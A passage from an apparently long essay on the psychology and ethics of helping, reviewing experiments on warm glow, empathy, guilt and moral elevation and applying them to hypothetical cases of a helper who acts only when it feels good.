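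For the group as a whole, the estimated weight on the child's books was 0.594 and the weight on the act of giving itself was 0.021. The choices of 37 students fitted pure altruism, 33 students cared about both the child's books and their own gift, and 8 cared only about their own gift. The other seven almost always gave everything or nothing, so the researchers could not estimate their motives. Any students who resemble the feeling-dependent helper are probably among the eight who cared only about their own gift, although some of those eight may have been following a rule about how much to give.

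These students decided in a quiet classroom, with money the experimenters had just given them, and the child was easy to sympathize with. So the experiment shows that most of them cared about the result when caring was easy.

### Duty as a term in the formula

Warm glow is a benefit that a person gains by helping. Economists have recently tried to model duty, which works more like a penalty for failing to help. In *A Model of Social Duties*, Ellingsen and Mohlin (2026) distinguish strict duties, which a person must fulfil, from liberal duties, which she ought to fulfil. This resembles Harman's distinction between what we have to do and what we should do. In their model, breaking a duty makes a person worse off in her own eyes, and the loss is larger when the duty is strict and when breaking it does more harm.

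In a working paper with the same title, Ellingsen and Mohlin (2022) give an example. If a person helps, she ends up with 0 and the other person with 3. If she doesn't, each of them has 1. Suppose the other person is entitled to 3, so refusing does him a harm of 2. If she feels 0.6 units of self-blame per unit of harm, refusing brings her 1.2 units of self-blame but leaves her only 1 better off, so she helps. At 0.4 per unit, the self-blame is only 0.8, so she refuses.

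The example depends on what the other person is entitled to. In the working paper, his entitlement is a compromise between the morally ideal outcome and the outcome a selfish person would choose. If the ideal has more than half the weight, he is entitled to 3, and otherwise only to 1. Ellingsen and Mohlin learn about entitlements by asking people how appropriate various acts are. That is a sensible way to find out what people believe about duty, but it cannot replace arguments about what duty requires.

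The model fits some behaviour that warm glow does not easily explain. In a *dictator experiment*, one person receives some money and decides how much to share with a stranger. When experimenters unexpectedly let people leave the game, those who had given more are the most likely to accept. People who enjoyed giving would be unlikely to want to leave. Many people also choose not to find out whether their decision will hurt the other person, like the walker in Carlsmith's story who would rather not see the river clearly.

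A Kantian would object that Ellingsen and Mohlin have modelled the wish to avoid self-reproach, which is itself an inclination. Fosgerau and Weibull's *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) leaves out this wish. Their consumer asks what would happen if other people followed her rule with a certain probability, and the higher that probability, the more moral she is. If it is one half and an untaxed product does 20 worth of damage to the environment, she buys the product only if it is worth at least 10 more to her than its price. Their theory is about shopping, and nobody has yet used it to predict who stops to help a man in the street.

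### Does giving make people happier?

For someone who helps only when it feels good, it matters how reliably helping produces that feeling. Dunn, Aknin and Norton (2008), in *Spending money on others promotes happiness*, found that people who spent more of their income on others were happier. Since happy people may simply be more generous, they also ran an experiment in which they gave 46 people $5 or $20 and assigned them to spend it that day on either themselves or somebody else. Those who spent it on others were happier that evening, and the amount made no difference.

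The result became famous, but it rested on few people and only just reached the usual standard of significance (p = 0.042). Dunn and her colleagues later tested the idea again with much larger samples, and published their plans in advance. The three experiments are in Aknin, Dunn and colleagues (2020), *Does spending money on others promote happiness?*

| People | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
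| 712 students | Bought something for themselves or for a stranger in need | Those who bought for the stranger were happier |
| 1,950 adults | Remembered spending money on themselves or on somebody else | No greater happiness from remembering a gift |
| 5,199 adults | The same, with changes to make them more engaged | Those who remembered a gift were slightly happier |

In the experiment with students, everybody chose from identical goody bags. Those who gave theirs away sent it to a sick child they never met, so the child's thanks can't explain why the givers felt better.

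A separate team, Kim, Adams and colleagues (2022), stayed closer to the original design. In *Prosocial spending encourages happiness*, they gave 133 students $10 each. Those who spent the money on someone else were no happier that evening than the others on the original measure, which combined eleven questions about mood. But when asked how happy they had been immediately after spending it, the givers averaged 4.36 on a five-point scale and the others 4.04. The difference is modest, about 0.4 of a standard deviation, and the team had not planned to rely on this question. Together, the results suggest that a small gift gives a brief lift that has largely gone by the evening.

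*The Emotional Rewards of Prosocial Spending Are Robust and Replicable* reviews all 15 preregistered experiments on the subject and concludes that the benefit is real, although the results look mixed. According to *A narrative review of the consistency, rigor and generalizability of experiments* (2025), only 19 per cent of experiments on helping and happiness recruited people outside rich Western countries, and most of those were too small to be reliable.

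Adults may report feeling happy after giving because they think generous people should, but this is less likely with small children. Tan, Van de Vondervoort and colleagues (2026) found in *Toddlers Are Happier Giving to Others Than to Themselves* that toddlers looked happier when they gave something away than when they received something or gave it to themselves. They also looked happier sharing than watching somebody else share.

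These findings don't show that people give for the pleasure of it. As Butler saw, a person may enjoy helping because she wanted the other person to be better off. The gifts in these experiments were also easy to enjoy giving. One of Kim's students, for example, bought a box of cookies for a friend. Other kinds of help, such as waiting with a man who swears at you, are harder to enjoy.

### Guilt and glow in different places

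Psychologists often treat the wish to feel good and the wish to avoid feeling bad as a single motive. In *Anticipated Guilt for Not Helping and Anticipated Warm Glow for Helping*, Erlandsson, Jungstrand and Västfjäll (2016) thought responsibility might affect the two differently. They asked people to imagine situations in which they could help, and to rate how guilty they would feel if they didn't and how good they would feel if they did.

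Each situation had two versions, one where the person had more responsibility to help and one where she had less. In one situation, hospitals are short of blood, and the donor clinic is either half an hour or four hours out of her way. In others, the researchers changed whether she had caused the problem, how close she was to the person in need, or whether she had made a promise.

In all four studies, people expected more guilt when they had more responsibility. In the first study, responsibility made no difference to the warm glow they expected from helping. In the second, people expected to feel better about helping when they were less responsible, and the same was true for many of the situations in the last two studies. Erlandsson and his co-authors conclude that people expect warm glow mainly when they do more than they are responsible for.

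If people are right about their feelings, someone who helps only when it feels good will be drawn towards optional good acts and away from the ones she must do. In case B, calling the ambulance takes ten minutes and nobody else is there, so her responsibility is high and she can expect little warm glow. She can expect much more from the gift to the clinic in case C, because it was optional.

People were predicting how they would feel in imagined situations, and they could have been wrong. But there is some evidence about actual feelings. In a study by Netta Weinstein and Richard Ryan that Erlandsson and colleagues discuss, people who gave more money felt better afterwards if they had chosen freely, and slightly worse if someone else had controlled the decision. Another study found more activity in the brain's reward areas when people gave voluntarily than when they had to.

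Guilt motivates people before they act, when they imagine how they will feel later, so it can't motivate someone who avoids thinking about what she has left undone. Among people who do think about it, those who expect to feel more guilt have stronger intentions to donate organs or bone marrow, even though neither is pleasant.

### One child or millions

Feelings also depend on how a charity presents a need. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people $5 for filling in a survey and then invited them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. People who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. Adding accurate statistics to Rokia's story therefore reduced the average donation. Psychologists call the preference for helping a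 single known person the *identifiable victim effect*.

The effect looks much smaller in later work. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 studies in 2016 and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between presenting an identified victim and giving. In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated one of the original experiments with about a thousand people and found no difference in donations between those shown the girl and those shown the statistics. Vivid stories may still raise money in some settings, but less reliably than fundraisers and many textbooks have assumed.

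Erlandsson's co-author Daniel Västfjäll found that people expect less warm glow from helping when they learn about other victims whom they can't help. If the doctor in case C had ended his talk by describing the children his clinic has to turn away, the woman might have felt less elated and given less, although the need would have been greater.

The man in case B is about as identifiable as a victim can be, since he is lying at her feet. But unlike Rokia, he smells and swears. Researchers have mostly studied this effect with appealing children, so we can't tell from their results how people feel about a repellent stranger.

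### What other people think of happy helpers

Most people don't suspect that someone who enjoys helping is "really doing it for herself". In six studies published in 2014, Alixandra Barasch and colleagues described helpers with different feelings and asked people to rate their character. People thought better of a donor who was moved by a cause than of one who gave without emotion. They also didn't hold it against a donor that giving made her feel good, because they took her feelings as a sign that she cared. They judged donors more harshly for giving to gain money or a good reputation.

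In another set of studies from 2014, George Newman and Daylian Cain also found that people judge ulterior motives harshly. People thought worse of a man who volunteered at a homeless shelter to impress a woman than of a man who took a job in a coffee shop for the same reason, even though only the volunteer had helped the homeless. They would presumably also have thought badly of Isserow's Arthur, who helps a friend only to impress somebody else.

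People treat warmth as a reason to admire a helper, so ordinary judgement is closer to Isserow and Arpaly's view than to Kant's. This doesn't show that Kant was wrong, since he expected people to find the happy philanthropist amiable. It also does little to defend someone who helps only when it feels good. The people in these studies took emotion as evidence of concern, and they might have withdrawn their praise if they had learned that the helper stepped round a sick man on the way home.

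### Elaine and the electric shocks

The psychologist Daniel Batson designed experiments to test whether people help for the sake of the person in need, which surveys of feelings can't show. He distinguishes *empathic concern*, a feeling directed at another person's welfare, from the personal distress of watching somebody suffer. Either feeling may make us help. But someone who only wants to stop feeling distressed can also walk away, which does nothing for a person who wants to end the other's suffering. So Batson made leaving easy for some people and hard for others.

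In 1981 Batson and his colleagues had 44 women students watch another young woman, Elaine, over what they thought was a live video link. Elaine appeared to be getting painful electric shocks in a study of work under stress, but she was an actor on tape. After two rounds, the experimenter asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place for the rest. Some students had learned beforehand that they would have to watch only two rounds, so they could refuse and leave. Others would have to watch all ten if they refused. The researchers also told half the students that Elaine shared their values and interests, which they expected to increase empathic concern, and the other half that she didn't.

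| | Could leave after two rounds | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed unlike them | 18% offered to take her place | 64% |
| Elaine seemed like them | 91% | 82% |

Students who felt little in common with Elaine mostly helped only if they would otherwise have had to watch, while those who felt close to her helped either way. Each group had only eleven students, so one student changes a figure by nine percentage points. But a second experiment, which influenced the students' feelings differently, found a similar pattern. Among students who were mainly distressed, 33 per cent helped when leaving was easy and 75 per cent when it was hard. Among those who mainly felt concern, 83 per cent helped when leaving was easy.

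However, a student who feels for Elaine might leave the room and still be sad at home, or ashamed of having left her there. In his *negative-state relief* model, Robert Cialdini argued that empathy makes people sad and that they help because helping cheers them up. In 1987 he and his colleagues told some students that a drug would keep their mood from changing for a while. Students who felt empathy but believed that helping could not cheer them up helped less.

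Batson's team replied in 1989 with experiments in which people expected something else to improve their mood soon. If they were helping only to cheer themselves up, they should have been less willing to help, but those who felt empathy helped just as much. Cialdini then proposed in 1997 that empathy makes us see part of ourselves in the other person, so helping them is partly helping ourselves. Batson's team tested this too and found no support for it.

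Batson thinks these experiments together make altruism by far the best explanation, because each selfish alternative has failed a test designed for it. Sober and Wilson were not persuaded, since a defender of egoism can always look for another reward that nobody has controlled for. They are right that this leaves altruism unproven, but it is a weaker reason to doubt altruism, because egoism becomes harder to believe when its defenders keep falling back on untested rewards.

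Another challenge to Batson is that concern for the person may not be what moves people to help. When Mark Wilhelm and René Bekkers took into account how responsible people felt for helping others, empathy predicted helping much less well, and often not significantly. So a sense of duty may explain some of the helping that Batson attributes to concern, though either motive would serve the man in the street better than a wish to feel good.

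Many later experiments tried to raise empathic concern by asking people to imagine how the other person felt. In 2020 William McAuliffe and colleagues combined the results of such studies and found that these instructions hardly increased concern compared with no instructions, which casts doubt on the method. Telling people to stay detached, however, reduced concern. People may therefore feel some concern for a suffering person by default, and may help less when something suppresses it, as disgust at the drunk man could.

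### When no good feeling is on offer

In case B, the woman can easily walk on, and she sees nothing she has in common with the man. Only 18 per cent of the students in that position helped Elaine, so we should expect much less help from people who have neither concern for the man nor a sense of responsibility for him. But helping Elaine meant taking painful shocks, while getting the man an ambulance takes ten minutes, and people expect to feel guilty about refusing such easy help. Many who feel no warmth towards him would probably call to avoid that guilt. The feeling-dependent helper would not, because neither avoiding guilt nor waiting beside him is a pleasure.

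Help is likely to fall further in case D. The woman has no special tie to her dying colleague and the work would take months, so she can expect little guilt if she declines. Erlandsson's results suggest that she might expect some warm glow from agreeing, because she doesn't have to. But the glow would have to last through many evenings with a bad-tempered man, and Kim's students had mostly lost theirs by the end of the day. Batson's experiments don't show whether empathic concern would last longer, since each student decided only once.

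## Experiments on moral inspiration

Warm glow comes from a person's own good deed, but the woman in case C was elated before she had given anything, because she had listened to a doctor who looks after sick children. Psychologists call feelings like hers *inspiration* or *elevation*, and some have tested whether these feelings make people more helpful.

### Being moved by someone else's goodness

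In 2003 the psychologists Todd Thrash and Andrew Elliot described what sets inspiration apart from other motives. Something outside a person evokes it, so she can't just decide to be inspired. It makes her aware of something better than her usual concerns, and it makes her want to act on it. They later distinguished being inspired *by* something from being inspired *to* do something. For example, a man may be inspired by a violinist's playing without being inspired to do anything himself.

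*Elevation* is the uplifted feeling people get from seeing someone else do something morally excellent. It is narrower than inspiration, which a mountain or a sonnet can also cause. Jonathan Haidt introduced the term in 2000, drawing on Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that even an imagined act of charity makes us want to be charitable ourselves. People who feel elevated often report warmth in the chest, tears or a lump in the throat, and a wish to become better.

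Haidt and Sara Algoe compared elevation with admiration for talent. *Observing prosociality and talent* (Gibhardt, Hepach and Henderson, 2024) reports that adults who watched a film about goodness wanted to do something for others, while those who watched a film about talent felt energetic and wanted to succeed themselves.

Elevation also differs from empathic concern in being a response to the person who helps rather than the person in need. The woman in case C may have felt both concern for the children and elevation at the doctor's devotion. If she felt mostly elevation, she might have given to almost any cause that evening. According to *Elevation, an emotion for prosocial contagion* (Sparks, Fessler and Holbrook, 2019), elevated people want to help in general, whereas grateful people want to repay somebody in particular. So her elation was no guide to whether the doctor's clinic or the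 one with the dull annual report would make better use of her money.

### Forty minutes of arithmetic

In 2010 Simone Schnall, Jean Roper and Daniel Fessler tested whether elevation makes people help. They showed 56 women in Plymouth a seven-minute clip of either Oprah Winfrey's talk show, in which musicians paid tribute to their former teachers, or a nature documentary about the deep sea. The women who had watched the musicians were more likely to tick a box offering to take part in another study without pay, but ticking the box doesn't show that they would have turned up.

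The researchers therefore ran another experiment, with 32 women students, that measured actual help. They added a group who watched the comedy *Fawlty Towers*, to check whether any good mood would have the same effect. After the film, the experimenter pretended that her computer had failed and told each student that she could leave early with full credit. As the student got up, the experimenter asked whether she would fill in a boring questionnaire for another project, and stressed that she could stop whenever she liked. The questionnaire had 85 simple maths problems.

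Students who had seen the musicians worked for 41 minutes on average, compared with 24 minutes for those who had seen the comedy and 20 for those who had seen the documentary. The more elevated a student felt, the longer she tended to work (a correlation of 0.49), while feeling happy or amused made no clear difference.

The film had made the students willing to do tedious maths. Elevation may therefore lead people to help even when they do not enjoy helping, though someone who helps only when the helping itself feels good would still have gone home. The evidence is thin, however, because each group had only about ten students, all women, who had already set aside an hour for the experiment.

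Elevated people might help because they compare themselves with the person in the film, feel inferior, and want to think better of themselves. Schnall and Roper tested this by first giving some people a chance to remind themselves of their own good points. If hurt pride were the explanation, these people should have helped less. Instead, they helped more when they felt elevated, especially if they had recalled their past kindnesses. This is surprising, because other psychologists have found that people who have just thought about their good deeds tend to behave worse.

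Elevation may also help people overcome dislike. In 2009 Dan Freeman, Karl Aquino and Brent McFerran studied white American students, including some who strongly favoured social hierarchy, an attitude linked to prejudice against black people. Students with this attitude normally give little to a black charity. After films or stories about compassion, students gave more to the United Negro College Fund, some of them out of their own $5 payment, and the attitude had less effect on how much they gave. If this result generalises, an uplifting film watched shortly beforehand might have made the feeling-dependent helper more willing to wait with the drunk man.

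### Real donations and stated intentions

Sparks and colleagues ran 15 studies with 8,118 people in all. In most of them, people watched either a Thai advertisement about a young man who gives money to a beggar, feeds a stray dog and helps a street vendor, or a film of a young man performing street acrobatics. Viewers enjoyed both films, but on a scale from 0 to 3 they rated their elevation at 2.01 after the advertisement and 0.57 after the acrobatics.

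In four of the studies, passers-by in Los Angeles received cash for taking part and could put any of it in an envelope for a children's hospital while the researcher looked away. Those who had seen the advertisement gave $3.25 on average, and the others gave $2.60. This is better evidence than ticking a box, because they gave real money and nobody was watching. But the 65-cent difference is tiny compared with three months' pay.

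In the online studies, people gave no money but said how likely they would be to let an imaginary employer deduct donations from their salary. The advertisement had a larger effect on these answers than on real donations, 0.47 standard deviations against 0.31. The two groups differed in other ways too, but researchers have found a similar gap for awe. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between awe and prosocial behavior*, combined experiments on awe and found an effect of 0.60 on how helpful people said they were or would be, and 0.34 on help that researchers observed directly. So experiments that measure only intentions may well exaggerate how much people would do.

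Elevation statistically accounted for nearly all of the difference in real donations between the two films, while a generally good mood accounted for about a sixth. But the researchers could assign people films, not feelings, so the advertisement may have influenced donors in other ways, such as by reminding them that people approve of generosity.

People who expected others to be fair and cooperative felt more elevated by the advertisement, but this expectation made little difference to how they felt after the acrobatics. Sparks and colleagues give an evolutionary explanation. Seeing someone be kind and benefit from it suggests that kindness is rewarded in this environment, and elevation prompts people to join in. A cynic is more likely to suspect a trick. The correlation was modest (0.22), but it suggests that the doctor's talk would have had less effect on a listener who thought most charities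 were frauds.

*Prosocial modeling* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2020) combined 88 studies, with 25,354 participants, in which people saw somebody else help. The average effect was 0.45 standard deviations, so a typical person who had seen somebody help was more helpful than about two thirds of those who had not. Elevation is only one possible reason, since people may also copy others or learn from them what is usual. The effect was larger when people could help the person they had watched, and when that person had received a reward. The paper also discusses publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish studies that find an effect, which would make the average too high.

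### Games, children and students

Later experimenters have had less success than Schnall. Pohling, Diessner and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Elevation and Economic Games*, showed American students either the Thai advertisement or a comedy scene. Gibhardt and colleagues showed 182 New Zealand children, aged six and a half to eight and a half, one film about kindness and another about talent. Wang, Zhou and Xun (2025), in *Effects of Moral Elevation on Children's Implicit and Explicit Prosociality*, showed some Chinese children aged nine to twelve a film about an old man whose manual labour paid for the education of 300 poor students, and showed others a comedy or a landscape film.

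Two other teams used questionnaires instead of films. Ding, Shao and colleagues (2018), in *How Can Prosocial Behavior Be Motivated?*, asked 264 Chinese students to recall a good deed and rate how it made them feel. Zhang, Bu and Liu (2026), in *Moral elevation and prosocial behavior in college students*, surveyed 1,261 students once.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Cost to the helper | Result |
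|---|---|---|---|
| Pohling and colleagues | How students would split an imaginary $100 with a stranger | None | They gave $48 after the advertisement and $39 after the comedy |
| Pohling and colleagues | Offers to join a difficult, unpaid study | A promise of time | 35% offered after the advertisement and 45% after the comedy, a difference that could be chance |
| Gibhardt and colleagues | How long children played a question game that earned food for people in need | Effort | No difference between the films |
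| Wang and colleagues | How much children said they would help in four imagined situations | None | No clear difference |
| Ding and colleagues | Minutes pledged to an unpaid survey | A promise of time | Students who felt more elevated pledged more |
| Zhang and colleagues | How helpful students said they were | None | Students who reported more elevation reported more helping |

Only Gibhardt and colleagues measured help that took any effort, and they found no difference. However, every child watched both films and there was no neutral film, so both films may have made them more helpful. It is also unclear whether the children felt elevation as adults do. They reported more warmth and care after the film about kindness, but felt more uplifted after the film about talent.

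Wang and colleagues also tested how quickly a different group of children connected words about themselves with words like "help" and "share". Children who had watched the film about the old man made these connections more readily than children who had watched the comedy. In the paper's summary, the researchers claim the same advantage over the landscape film, but that difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.053). A child who readily makes these connections may still not share.

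In Pohling's experiment, the researchers expected certain students to feel more elevated than others, but none of the personality traits they measured affected that. Personality did affect whether the feeling led students to give more of the imaginary money. The advertisement had a bigger effect on giving among students who are often moved by other people's goodness and those who enjoy thinking hard. The researchers had left out students who gave away the whole $100, because people rarely do that with real money, and the result for enjoying thought became weaker when they included them. If the pattern is real, it fits Thrash and Elliot's distinction, because two people may be equally inspired by a good man but only one of them inspired to act.

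In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, the link between elevation and helping was stronger among students with less empathy. Perhaps seeing other people's goodness can partly make up for a lack of feeling for those in need. But a single survey can't show whether elevation or helping came first, and generous students may notice and remember more good deeds.

None of these studies shows how long the effect lasts. In all the film experiments, the researchers measured helping, or the intention to help, in the same session. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which 37 per cent more people volunteered three months after an uplifting experience, but they did not follow up the children in their own study. In 2010 Keith Cox reported that students who had felt more elevation on a volunteering trip did more voluntary work connected with the trip three months later. However, the students who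 felt most elevated may already have cared most, and they had also met the people they were helping.

### When a good example puts people off

People may also fail to imitate a good example because it seems out of reach. In experiments published in 2017, Hyemin Han and colleagues had some university students read about people whose voluntary work they could realistically copy, and others read about people who had done extraordinary amounts. The first group later reported doing more voluntary work than the second. In middle-school classes, examples set by fellow pupils led to more voluntary work than those set by famous historical figures.

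In 2022 Han, Clifford Workman, Joshua May and colleagues tested whether a fellow pupil inspires readers more than a saint does because the pupil's good deeds are easier to copy or because the pupil is more like the reader. They varied how much the person in a story resembled the reader and how much the good deed demanded, and found that resemblance mattered more. They measured only small donations and intentions to volunteer, so we do not know what makes people willing to give up a great deal. Still, the doctor in case C might have had more success if he had also introduced a donor with an ordinary job and salary.

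Good people can also annoy us. In 2012 Julia Minson and Benoît Monin asked meat eaters what words came to mind when they thought of vegetarians, and 47 per cent gave negative ones. Those who more strongly expected vegetarians to feel morally superior gave more negative words. In another experiment, meat eaters rated vegetarians less favourably if they had first imagined how vegetarians would judge them. Minson and Monin call this *do-gooder derogation*, and think people disparage those who act on moral principle because they expect those people to judge them.

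In an earlier study, Monin and other colleagues found that students who had gone along with a racist task disliked somebody who refused, while people who had only watched liked him. The dislike disappeared when students had first described a quality or value important to them. This fits what Schnall and Roper found. People who feel secure about their own goodness are more likely to welcome a good example than to resent it. The feeling-dependent helper might be delighted by the doctor's talk and still dislike a friend who had called an ambulance for the drunk man, because the friend's conduct would remind her of her own.

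In *Praise is for actions that are neither expected nor required* (Anderson et al., 2024), 150 Americans each named one act that was a duty and one that went beyond duty. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much praise a person deserves for doing each act and how much blame for not doing it.

| | Duty | Beyond duty |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for doing it | 3.84 | 5.53 |
| Blame for not doing it | 4.81 | 3.26 |

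Other participants predicted that a person would repeat an act after being praised for it. But when people read about good behaviour in an unfamiliar place, such as a foreign country, those who learned that someone had been praised for it thought the behaviour was less common and less expected, and that people would be less likely to do it. If nobody praises a man for returning a lost wallet, a visitor may conclude that everybody there returns wallets.

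These were judgements about imagined people, so Anderson et al. have not shown that praise reduces good behaviour in real life. Their results seem to conflict with Jung and colleagues' finding that people copy a helper more readily if she receives a reward. Both findings could be right, because a reward makes helping look worthwhile even if it also makes it look unusual. People who inferred from praise that the gift to the clinic was unusual and not required would be correct. The same inference would do more harm in case B. If a newspaper praised a passer-by as a hero for calling an ambulance, readers might conclude that it was acceptable to walk on.

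### Zagzebski's theory of admiration

Linda Zagzebski, in a theory she set out most fully in 2017, holds that we learn what goodness is by identifying people we admire and studying them. Most philosophers who discuss moral exemplars instead start with a theory of what is good and use it to explain why certain people are admirable.

Zagzebski's account of good people borrows from philosophers of language, including Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. People could talk about water for thousands of years before anybody knew that it was H₂O, because they could point to samples and mean "stuff like that". Chemists later discovered what the samples had in common. Similarly, Zagzebski says, we can point to a few outstanding people and mean "persons like that" when we speak of good people. Stories and psychological research, such as Colby and Damon's interviews with moral exemplars, can then reveal what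 makes them good, roughly as chemistry revealed what water is.

In Zagzebski's theory, admiration identifies the people worth studying and makes us want to be like them. She trusts only admiration that survives reflection. She defines a virtue as a trait that we admire in an exemplar after reflection, and a duty as an act that an exemplar demands of both herself and other people.

If Zagzebski is right, the elation in case C may have helped the woman see that the doctor's way of life was good. But on reflection she would notice that she admires him for his steadiness. He presumably treats sick children even when he is tired and their parents are rude, and she would think less of him if he didn't. Her gift copies his generosity, but to imitate what makes him admirable, she would also have to help people when she did not feel like it.

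Admiration can also mislead people for a long time. One of Zagzebski's main examples was Jean Vanier, who founded L'Arche, a network of communities where people with and without learning disabilities live together. In 2020, the year after his death, an inquiry published by L'Arche found that he had sexually abused several women. Zagzebski can answer that people also mistook fool's gold for gold, and that further investigation corrected the mistake. That is a fair reply for the long run, but a listener at a doctor's talk has only an hour to judge him, and a charming fraud might move her just as much.

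Admiration also probably does not always make people want to imitate the person they admire. Archer argues that it moves us more broadly to promote the value we see in that person. Someone who admires the doctor may reasonably pay for medicines rather than apply to medical school. Schnall's experiment gives his view some support, because her students watched a film about teachers and then helped by doing maths rather than by teaching.

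### What saints and heroes cannot teach

Some heroes, including the rescuers, insist that they only did what they had to. If exemplars show us what is good, as Zagzebski's theory holds, perhaps we should also believe them when they say this, and conclude that duty demands far more of us than we thought.

Alfred Archer and Matthew Dennis reject this conclusion. They accept that moral exemplars can teach us a great deal, but deny that exemplars are experts on every part of morality. Being outstanding at something does not make a person a good judge of how much of it everyone else must do. A concert pianist can teach a beginner a lot about phrasing and practice, but if she adds that anyone who owns a piano must practise for six hours a day, the beginner may suspect that she has lost sight of what music is to other people. Similarly, a rescuer can show us how to notice people in danger, and that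 an ordinary person can protect them, but may still be wrong that we would all have to do the same.

This limits what we can learn from testimony like Weidner's, but not all such testimony is about duty. Zagzebski's definition of duty may also be less demanding than it looks. She says that a duty is what exemplars demand of others as well as of themselves. Rescuers seldom blame people who did less, so their acts would often not count as duties. Archer and Dennis's argument is strongest against someone who reads "I had to" as "everyone has to".

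Wolf's doubts about moral saints are another reason to be selective, since a person may admire a saint's compassion without wanting such a narrow life. But none of this excuses the helper in case B. She does not need a saint's advice to know that she should call an ambulance, and the passers-by who would have called one are not moral experts either.

### After the talk

The experiments suggest that elevation can make people more generous in the minutes after it arises. That is long enough to make a large gift. The woman in case C could transfer three months' pay on her phone before she left the hall, while the doctor's words were still affecting her. But nobody has shown that elevation can bring about a sacrifice of that size. The people in Los Angeles gave away an extra 65 cents, and Schnall's students gave up about twenty extra minutes.

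She bears most of the cost after the money has gone, on days when she no longer feels elated. She may have to cancel a holiday and repair her old car instead of replacing it. She cannot undo the gift, so it does not depend on her staying inspired. If she had promised the clinic a quarter of her pay every month for a year, the total would have been the same, but she would have had twelve chances to stop.

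Case D is harder still, because nursing the dying colleague would require a new effort every evening. A film about a devoted nurse might persuade her to go on Monday, but the experiments give no evidence that it would still help on Thursday, after he had been rude to her three times. She could watch another film or talk to a nurse she admires, and people in demanding work sometimes return to such examples for encouragement. But no experimenter has tested whether elevation keeps its strength when people rely on it day after day.

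Inspiration is probably more useful to her if she uses it to make a decision that will not need renewing. On the evening of the talk she could set up a monthly payment, or tell the dying man's doctor that she will come on Sundays and ask him to expect her. She would then not need to feel inspired to continue, because stopping would require her to cancel.
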